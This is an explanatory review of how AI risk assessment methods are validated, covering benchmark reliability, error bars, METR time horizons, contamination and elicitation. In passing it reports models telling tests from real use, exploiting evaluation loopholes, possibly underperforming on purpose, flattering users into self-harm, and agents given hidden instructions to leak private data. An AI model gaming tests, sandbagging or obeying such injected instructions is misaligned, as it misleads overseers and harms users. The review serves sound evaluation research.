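# The scientific evidence base for AI risk assessment methods

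## What it means to validate an AI risk assessment method

AI risk assessment means identifying the harms that an AI model could cause, analysing how likely and how severe they are, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. General-purpose models are the hardest to assess. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry, draft letters and, increasingly, operate a computer by itself. Because it has no single intended use, nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail or all the people who might misuse it. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers therefore test models, reason about the possible consequences, and estimate what they cannot determine directly.

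Validating an AI risk assessment method means checking whether its results are as trustworthy as people assume. A doctor who uses a thermometer relies on someone having checked thermometers against another measure. Such checks are new for AI models, and the tools used to assess the models often go out of date within months.

### From a model to a decision

Engineers worked out the steps of risk assessment for medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants long before general-purpose AI existed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on AI stage by stage, following the general standard ISO 31000. Under that standard, assessors identify risks, analyse them, and compare the result with criteria the organisation set beforehand. For an AI model, this means starting from a property of the model, describing a scenario in which it leads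 to harm, estimating the probability and severity of that harm, and using those estimates to make a decision.

The property may be a capability, meaning what the model can do at its best, or a propensity, meaning what it tends to do unprompted. For example, one model may be able to write malware but never do so unless a user asks, while another may routinely flatter users who haven't asked for flattery. Testing a capability means looking for the most the model can do, so it requires elicitation, which is drawing out the model's full ability with prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Propensity tests instead observe the model's ordinary behavior, which heavy prompting would disturb.

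A scenario describes who does what with that property, and to whom. In a simplified case that Ziosi and colleagues describe, moderately resourced criminals aim ransomware at small firms and use AI to harvest email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. Each step now takes less skill and time, so attacks may become more frequent and more successful. The assessor then has to estimate the size of both increases and how much harm the victims would suffer. Without those figures, or at least a defensible ranking, no one can decide whether to accept the risk, add safeguards and assess it again, or hold the model back. AI developers mostly set their own criteria for this decision, whereas in aviation the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

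Several methods supply evidence about the model's properties. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Task-based tests give the model tools and a longer job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts prepared for governments, gives an example from the final of a US government competition, where an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In red-teaming, people or automated programs attack a model to find dangerous behaviour and ways around its safeguards.

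Uplift studies include the human user in the measurement by comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Risk models set out the steps from a model's properties to a harm, with or without probabilities. Experts estimate quantities that nobody has measured, sometimes through the Delphi method, in which a panel answers successive rounds of questionnaires. Monitoring after release gathers usage data and incident reports, so that assessors can compare their predictions with what happened.

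*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first edition of the same review, described the usual way to assess AI risk as running tests on a finished model and then translating the results into estimates of risk. Traditional safety engineering begins earlier, with an analysis of causes and consequences before the design is complete. When assessment starts with tests, a model can pass them all and still pose a serious risk, because nobody writes a test for a scenario they haven't thought of.

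### One virology test, five questions

A developer might use a multiple-choice test of practical virology to judge whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Five separate things determine how much an assessor can conclude from such a score.

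Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Generative models can give different answers to the same input, and Bengio cites research in which small changes to a prompt significantly affected benchmark performance. If a model scores 80% on a virology test but 65% after someone reorders the answer options, a ten-point lead over another model is weak evidence that the first model knows more virology.

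A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. On a multiple-choice virology test, models can sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as discarding options merely because they look implausible. The score then reflects skill at multiple choice as much as skill at virology. Even a perfectly reliable test can lack construct validity, because the shortcut may work every time.

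A result has internal validity if it is correct for the setting in which the test was run. Suppose a test compares a model with human experts, but the questions had leaked into the model's training data, only the experts had a time limit, or the model's safety training made it refuse a third of the questions. The claim that the model did better or worse than the experts would then be wrong even for that test.

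External validity is whether a result holds outside the test setting. The test poses a clear question and lists the right answer among the options, but a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask, and has to describe a cloudy flask in words and carry out the advice by hand. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts argue that acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and executing complex procedures remain significant obstacles for novices. Researchers cannot settle this by having novices try to make a real weapon, since doing so could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. They often use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, which requires a further inference from the substitute to the weapon.

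Predictive validity is whether an assessment result predicts what later happens, such as harm after a model's release. Checking it directly requires a record of whether harm followed the release of high-scoring models more often than low-scoring ones. No such record exists for rare catastrophes, but assessors can check more immediate predictions, such as whether higher-scoring models give more help to volunteers in a laboratory. For common harms, such as fraud or faulty code, the direct check is possible in principle.

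A tester can improve reliability by running a test many more times and averaging the results, but repetition cannot make a test valid if it measures the wrong thing. Bengio also lists practicality as a requirement, covering time, cost, computing resources and the burden on evaluators, but ranks it below validity and reliability for any rigorous assessment.

### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

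Bengio uses a definition of risk that combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A benchmark score measures neither, so Ziosi and colleagues caution that capability results alone cannot measure risk. They add that developers have little guidance on how to use such results in a risk model.

A small calculation with invented numbers makes the gap visible. Let *n* people a year attempt a harmful project with three steps: obtaining materials, solving the technical problems, and carrying out the attack. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the chances of getting past each step, given success at the one before, and let *s* be the harm from one success. Expected harm per year is then

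*n* × *a* × *b* × *c* × *s*.

The virology test bears mainly on *b*. If a model's advice raises *b* from 0.1 to 0.9 and everything else stays fixed, expected harm rises ninefold. With ten attempts a year and *a* = *c* = 0.5, expected successes rise from 0.25 a year to 2.25. With *a* = *c* = 0.01, they rise from one in 10,000 years to roughly one in 1,100. The test score and the ninefold rise are the same in both cases, but the level of risk differs by a factor of 2,500. The test doesn't measure *b* directly either, because somebody has to decide what 80% on a written paper implies for a person in a laboratory. The model might also increase *n* if more people think the project is worth trying.

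These quantities also depend on who can access the model, with which tools, and under which safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers focus on capabilities and propensities and examine deployment conditions less systematically.

The direction of the error is also unknown. Bengio and colleagues note that a benchmark of hacking ability can overstate performance if the model saw the test data in training. It can understate real-world risk if the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, or if the model fails at a point where a human partner would easily have stepped in. An assessor could discount scores that were always too high, but here it is uncertain whether to adjust them up or down.

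Benchmark scores can also fail to reflect a model's propensities. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

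### What a science of evaluation needs

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI testing would need to count as a science. It is a position paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft Research, several universities and other organisations, and its evidence comes largely from the history of other fields. On their account, a science has theories that researchers can express as testable hypotheses. Its instruments give consistent results (reliability and internal validity), and those results generalise (external validity). Researchers also refine the instruments repeatedly and learn from doing so. Current practice falls well short on theory. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a field that has no general theory of measurement and whose results are largely incomparable.

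Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. First, metrics have to track real-world performance, which requires monitoring after release as well as testing before it. Reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Second, metrics have to change as understanding grows. Work on car safety focused first on drivers' mistakes, then on how well the vehicle withstands a crash, and in Europe it came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Third, the institutions that run the tests, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medicines, need funding. AI evaluation fell far short on the first lesson. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

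The comparison is more persuasive for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones. Cars crash every day and millions of people receive vaccines, so researchers soon get data that contradict a bad metric. But they may wait decades for any outcome that could correct a test for bioweapon risk. For such risks, the iteration that Weidinger and colleagues want would have to rely on intermediate results and on the quality of the reasoning that connects those results to the harm.

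### The verdict of the International AI Safety Report

The two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* come closest to a collective judgement on the state of these methods. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the series, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Both editions are useful as summaries of existing research, but they contain no new tests of any method.

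In January 2025 Bengio wrote that an "evaluation gap" persisted, meaning that safety evaluations were not thorough enough for the governance frameworks and company commitments that already relied on them. He called the science of evaluating general-purpose AI and predicting its effects "immature", and found no fully validated, systematic way to assess how severe and how likely its harms are. One of his examples was o1, an OpenAI model whose safety training users subverted within days of its release.

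The February 2026 edition keeps the phrase "evaluation gap" but changes its meaning. In 2025, it meant that testing did not meet the demands that policy placed on it. Bengio and colleagues now use it to mean that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. This is a problem of external and predictive validity, and it would exist even if no law or commitment mentioned tests. They still judge research on metrics to be immature and fragmented. They write that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are supposed to assess, and that no test before release can anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training.

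In the later edition, Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release became harder over the year, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. There was also progress. The 2025 edition had already noted new research on reproducibility and on test questions leaking into training data, and by 2026 several jurisdictions had begun to require disclosures that may give outsiders more to check.

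### Release decisions and legal duties

Companies already act on these results. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents in which developers set out which risks they test for, at what thresholds they act, and how. Many commitments take an if-then form. For example, if tests indicate that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer adds security measures, restricts deployment and monitors use. Under Meta's framework, the company does not release a model rated "high" risk and stops developing one rated "critical".

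Several decisions in 2025 depended on what tests could not establish. Bengio and colleagues recount that Anthropic found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but released it under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but it does not solve the measurement problem. If the models did not pose this risk, the safeguards obstructed legitimate biologists for little benefit. A test that wrongly indicated the models were safe would have done far more harm. According to the same review, there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

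Lawmakers have begun to rely on the same assessment methods. The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, places safety duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which has its own definitions of validity, describes how providers can meet those duties through model evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks. The Oxford Internet Institute, in *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, observes that the AI Act itself refers to benchmarks and warns that unsound ones may mislead regulators as well as developers. Gasser (2026) argues that the competitive pressures and institutional incentives that shape AI models also shape the measurements meant to verify them.

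## Reviews and statistical studies of benchmarks

Benchmarks supply much of the evidence in AI risk assessments. They are easier to check than the other methods because designers often publish the questions, the scoring rules and a paper about them. Some researchers have read those papers and recorded the designers' methods. Others have run many models on many benchmarks and examined whether the scores are related as expected.

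### How designers build benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark.

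For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about the phenomenon the designers wanted to measure, the task they chose, the metric they used to score answers, and the claims they made. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A problem with any of these four elements can undermine construct validity.

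Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something that researchers define in conflicting ways or not clearly at all, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. Such sampling can distort results in ways that are hard to see. For example, if a benchmark takes its questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the numbers will have been chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

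These figures describe what designers reported, and a benchmark without error bars may still rank models correctly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes the same point about the 16% figure. The coding was also somewhat subjective. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the percentages are approximate. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the review's findings apply mainly to capability tests.

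*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only risks that the designers had specified in advance, typically with fixed prompts, while two could reveal kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen. For 166, the main or only result was a pass rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

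Benchmarks don't measure probability either, because their designers choose how often each kind of request appears. Yu and colleagues propose a rough correction, which multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 15.2% of its sexual ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.9% were sexual. Multiplying gives one unrefused request in about 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in about 110 for sexual content, so the gap grows from about sevenfold to about eight-hundredfold. The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula. The calculation still omits severity, and one bad answer to a suicidal person may matter more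 than hundreds of explicit stories.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

Psychologists check a new test partly by comparing it with others. Two tests of anxiety should put people in much the same order (convergent validity), and a test of anxiety should agree less closely with a test of arithmetic (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on output formatting, then compared the model rankings on the other 48.

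Benchmarks for the same capability ranked the models in similar orders, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. Many pairs of refusal tests, of bias tests and of tests of the ability to detect unsafe content produced rankings with correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues do not infer that the tests are badly made. "Bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, in which case good tests of each would rank models differently. But a single bias score would then have no clear meaning. Developers often report accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ as their only bias score, and low accuracy can also result from poor reasoning. For example, one BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" either because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy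 correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues also sorted a subset of the benchmarks by scoring method, which was multiple choice, an exact match with a reference answer, or a judgement by another language model. Sharing a scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

The BBQ result fits a wider suspicion that safety scores may improve merely because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this by condensing each model's results on capability benchmarks into one number and correlating it with scores on safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to fixed attacks. The correlation was much weaker for tests of calibration, which measure whether a model's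 confidence matches its accuracy. More capable models did worse on weaponisation risk. The title refers to the danger that a developer presents ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A model that knows more can tell the truth more often, and users who want true answers benefit whatever the cause. But citing the score as evidence that safety work succeeded is a problem, because a larger model without that work might have scored just as well. A separate problem is that a benchmark that averages truthfulness with a dangerous capability such as weaponisation could show no change when truthfulness improved and weaponisation risk rose.

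In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined why five safety benchmarks disagree even though all five draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a language model with instructions for judging whether a response is unsafe. They ran 13 open models on every set of prompts and scored each response with all five scorers.

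The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses to its prompts unsafe, while the other scorers marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses unsafe. The scorer that required specific harmful details gave the lowest figure, and the one that counted almost any answer as a failure gave the highest. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did. With 13 models, the statistical support for that comparison is borderline, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

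The models' rankings were more stable than their rates of unsafe responses. The safest model stayed among the safest three in every combination, and two models with their refusal training deliberately removed stayed among the worst four. Between these extremes, a model adapted for finance moved across nine of the thirteen places. A regulator could use these benchmarks to spot a model with no safeguards. It would be much harder to use them to choose between two ordinary models or to set a legal limit on unsafe responses. The same model could meet or miss a 20% limit, for example, depending on the scorer.

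### Error bars and related tasks

Even a benchmark that measures the right thing contains only a sample of the possible tasks. The resulting uncertainty is simple to estimate, but most of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review didn't do so.

Suppose that a model passes 15 of 50 tasks, or 30%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error, which is the typical gap between the measured rate and the rate over an unlimited supply of similar tasks, is

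√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 17% to 43%.

However, tasks are seldom independent. Five questions about one laboratory protocol, for example, may test much of the same knowledge, so a model that answers one correctly tends to answer the others correctly too. Suppose the 50 tasks form ten families of five, and the correlation between results within a family is 0.5. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, and the standard error by √3, to about 11 points. The interval widens to between 8% and 52%, and the 50 tasks give only as much precision as about 17 independent ones. Running the same tasks again won't fix this, because repetition averages out the model's variation between runs but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

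A comparison between two models on the same test can be more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest. If the sample happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both scores drop, and much of that error cancels when an analyst compares the models task by task. This helps show which model is better, but not whether a model's success rate is above a fixed threshold.

### What zero failures can show

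Error bars matter most when a test finds no failures. Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. The formula above gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that 300 trials had established perfect safety. A better approach is to calculate how high the true failure rate could be before 300 refusals in a row became unlikely. If the model fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.01. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For any large number of trials with no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

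A test of 300 trials without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, a million requests like those in the test would produce 10,000 failures. If only one use in a thousand involves such a request, a million uses would produce about ten. The true rate may be far lower, but the test gives no evidence of that. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

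The bound also assumes that every trial adds new information. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated set of results from the research non-profit METR, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability on every run and failed another third on every run. If refusals are similarly consistent, a tester who sends 30 different requests ten times each has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the bound rises to almost 10%.

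Attackers choose their requests rather than sampling them at random, and they can rephrase a refused question and try again. If a model's safeguards fail on 1% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers describe results such as refusal rates as an "observed frequency" instead of a "probability". This seems right, since a refusal rate describes one set of prompts and a determined user will look for others.

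### How METR calculates a time horizon

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 60% on one may be more impressive than 90% on another. METR tries to avoid this problem by expressing a model's ability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, since it usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

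The calculation starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable human time, it relies on an estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to the results, which can be written as

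*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within those families, then of attempts at each task. It then refits the curve and repeats the whole process many times. Sampling families first deals with the clustering problem described above. The resulting intervals are wide, as the following figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) show. The last row comes from a post by METR researcher Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

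| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

These intervals leave out some of the error. The bootstrap treats the task lengths as exact, but METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those few surprising failures on easy tasks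 made the curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the use of time horizons to measure AI ability. The measure is sound only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, fitting whatever rising curve best related human time to AI difficulty. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their statistical model also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the best of METR's methods that they tried.

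Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated growth rate of time horizons less than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects both the growth rate and the level. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, its time horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

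### Contamination by training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers have entered a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. Public benchmarks are the most likely to be contaminated. New benchmarks can be contaminated too if they reuse old questions, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones. Contamination inflates scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, but on tests of refusals it makes a model look safer than it is, because the model may learn to refuse the published prompts and still answer similar ones.

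Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing results on public and private tasks. METR has published about 15% of its suite, with solutions, and has asked developers not to train on them. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% time horizon by only 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems on which the model did far better than its predecessor.

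Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems in general. That may well be correct, but the comparison can't confirm it, because all five RE-Bench tasks are public and the suite has no private tasks of the same kind. A cleaner check would require writing new problems of matching type and difficulty and keeping them secret.

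### When the tasks run out

Saturation occurs when models do so well on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes them. On a question-and-answer test, the scores cluster near the top. On METR's suite, the horizon can no longer be estimated precisely, because it depends on finding the task length at which success falls to 50%, and a model that passes most of the longest tasks leaves little data beyond that point. If a model passed every task, the results would set a minimum for its horizon but no maximum. The shortage of data is why the upper limit for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, although no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

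Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them too. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so a single 40-hour task would take up to 160 hours of skilled work before any model attempted it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next evaluations of public models in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also reports that, on METR's chart, the length of task that leading models can complete had been doubling every four months. At that rate, if a suite's longest useful tasks are four times as long as those the best model can complete, models would reach that length in about eight months.

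METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one task models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks delay saturation and more closely resemble researchers' work. But their results depend on who judges them and by what standard, which is the problem Khan and Hadfield-Menell found with automated scorers.

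Extrapolation is an easier response to saturation, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a reason for caution. At an 80% success rate, extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI's models achieved on the company's internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Analysts had derived the extrapolated horizons from scores on a different capability index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, the gap is far larger than the uncertainty intervals around METR's own estimates, and real work inside a company is much less tidy than a self-contained task with an automatic scorer.

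### The case for benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these findings and still argue that no other method needs so few resources, is as easy to repeat or compares models as well. Sets of questions do need few resources. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of time on high-end processors to collect their results, a small amount by the standards of AI development. Agent tasks need more. METR takes at least one to two weeks for each model, partly because staff must check whether the model exploited loopholes in the scoring.

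The repeatability of benchmark rankings depends on the format of the test. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an established benchmarking project, for the few models that both had tested. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on four others, where the model wrote a free answer and a program looked for an exact match. The lower correlation probably arose because HELM had shown the models worked examples and Desai's team had not. Researchers can find such a discrepancy and trace its cause when a benchmark is published, which is harder with an expert's unrecorded judgement.

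For risk assessment, benchmarks are most valuable for ruling risks out. If a harmful project requires a certain skill, and a model fails even easy tests of that skill, then the model probably can't contribute much to the project. Because the project is harder than the tests, this inference doesn't require scores to match real-world performance. However, testers must draw out the model's full ability and run enough trials. A model that fails 50 out of 50 independent tasks could still have a success rate of almost 6%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 70% chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries, and could identify it if each result can be checked, as with software that either breaks into a system or doesn't.

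The argument also works best for weak models. Once a model passes the easy tests, the assessor can no longer use the benchmark to show that it is safe, which was roughly Anthropic's position with Claude Opus 4. Because time horizons are doubling about every four months, finding that one model is too weak to be dangerous gives little assurance about its successor.

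## Experiments that repeat a test or change how it is run

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the model would also fail a better-run test. A different prompt, a larger computing budget or another grader can change the same model's score. Researchers can measure these effects by repeating the test with one change, as nine government bodies did together in 2025.

### Why elicitation produces a lower bound

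The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described its elicitation methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff rewrite prompts and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They also train the model further on the kind of task being tested, try to break its safeguards, and build scaffolding, software that gives the model tools and calls it repeatedly.

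Call one combination of these choices a set-up, *s*, and let *p*(*s*) be the model's true success rate with it. Let *S* be all the set-ups that some group of users could manage. The model's capability in those users' hands is its success rate with the best of them:

*C* = max *p*(*s*), over all *s* in *S*.

A tester has time to try only some of the set-ups in *S*, so the best success rate among them is a lower bound on *C*. A model that fails to break into a server with fifty set-ups might still succeed with another, whereas a single success shows that it can break into that server. *S* also grows after release as users write better tools, so *C* can rise without any change to the model. A model that deliberately underperformed would lower the tester's result further.

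Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to harmful behaviour in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's excessive flattery of its users, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. In a large public competition the same year, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Testers can reduce this bias by using versions of a model without refusal training, giving the model tools, or slightly modifying its internal workings. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude that no established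 method can estimate worst-case risk with high confidence.

The lower bound applies to true success rates, but a measured score can be too high by luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of 50 tasks, whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 20 prompts. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 63% on average, so a tester who reports only that score will overstate the model's true success rate by about 13 points on average.

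The remedy is to choose the set-up on one group of test items and measure the final score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests exploring by hand with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the items, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. It calls tuning and reporting on the same items "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

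The split makes the final score less precise. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, it leaves 8 to 12 for that score, and with ten tasks the standard error at a 50% success rate is about 16 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. Testers with small sets of expensive agent tasks may have to choose between a biased score and a very imprecise one.

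### What the safety institutes tested together

The same network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists a pilot by the US, UK and Singapore institutes in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025, which the US did not join. It found no later exercise by the whole network. Two members, Singapore and South Korea, continued part of the work in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents mishandle sensitive data during 12 routine office and web tasks.

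*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise. The exercise aimed to learn about testing methods, so the report refers to the models by letters instead of names. In one part, Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Other institutes helped translate the tasks and grade the results.

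Model A handled between 33% and 57% of the tasks safely, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. No language was consistently safer across models and types of task. Some of the variation came from tool failures unrelated to safety, because translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that the agent needed. Each model was run only once in each language, and a gap of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

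The scores also depended on how a pass was defined. On some harmless tasks, an agent that posted a password in public failed the safety test, but so did an agent that couldn't use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in technical failures of this second kind. A more competent model could therefore get a better safety score without being more careful. The graders separately recorded several other qualities, including invented content and inconsistent reasoning, which helps to show whether a better score reflects competence or care.

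### Changing one setting at a time

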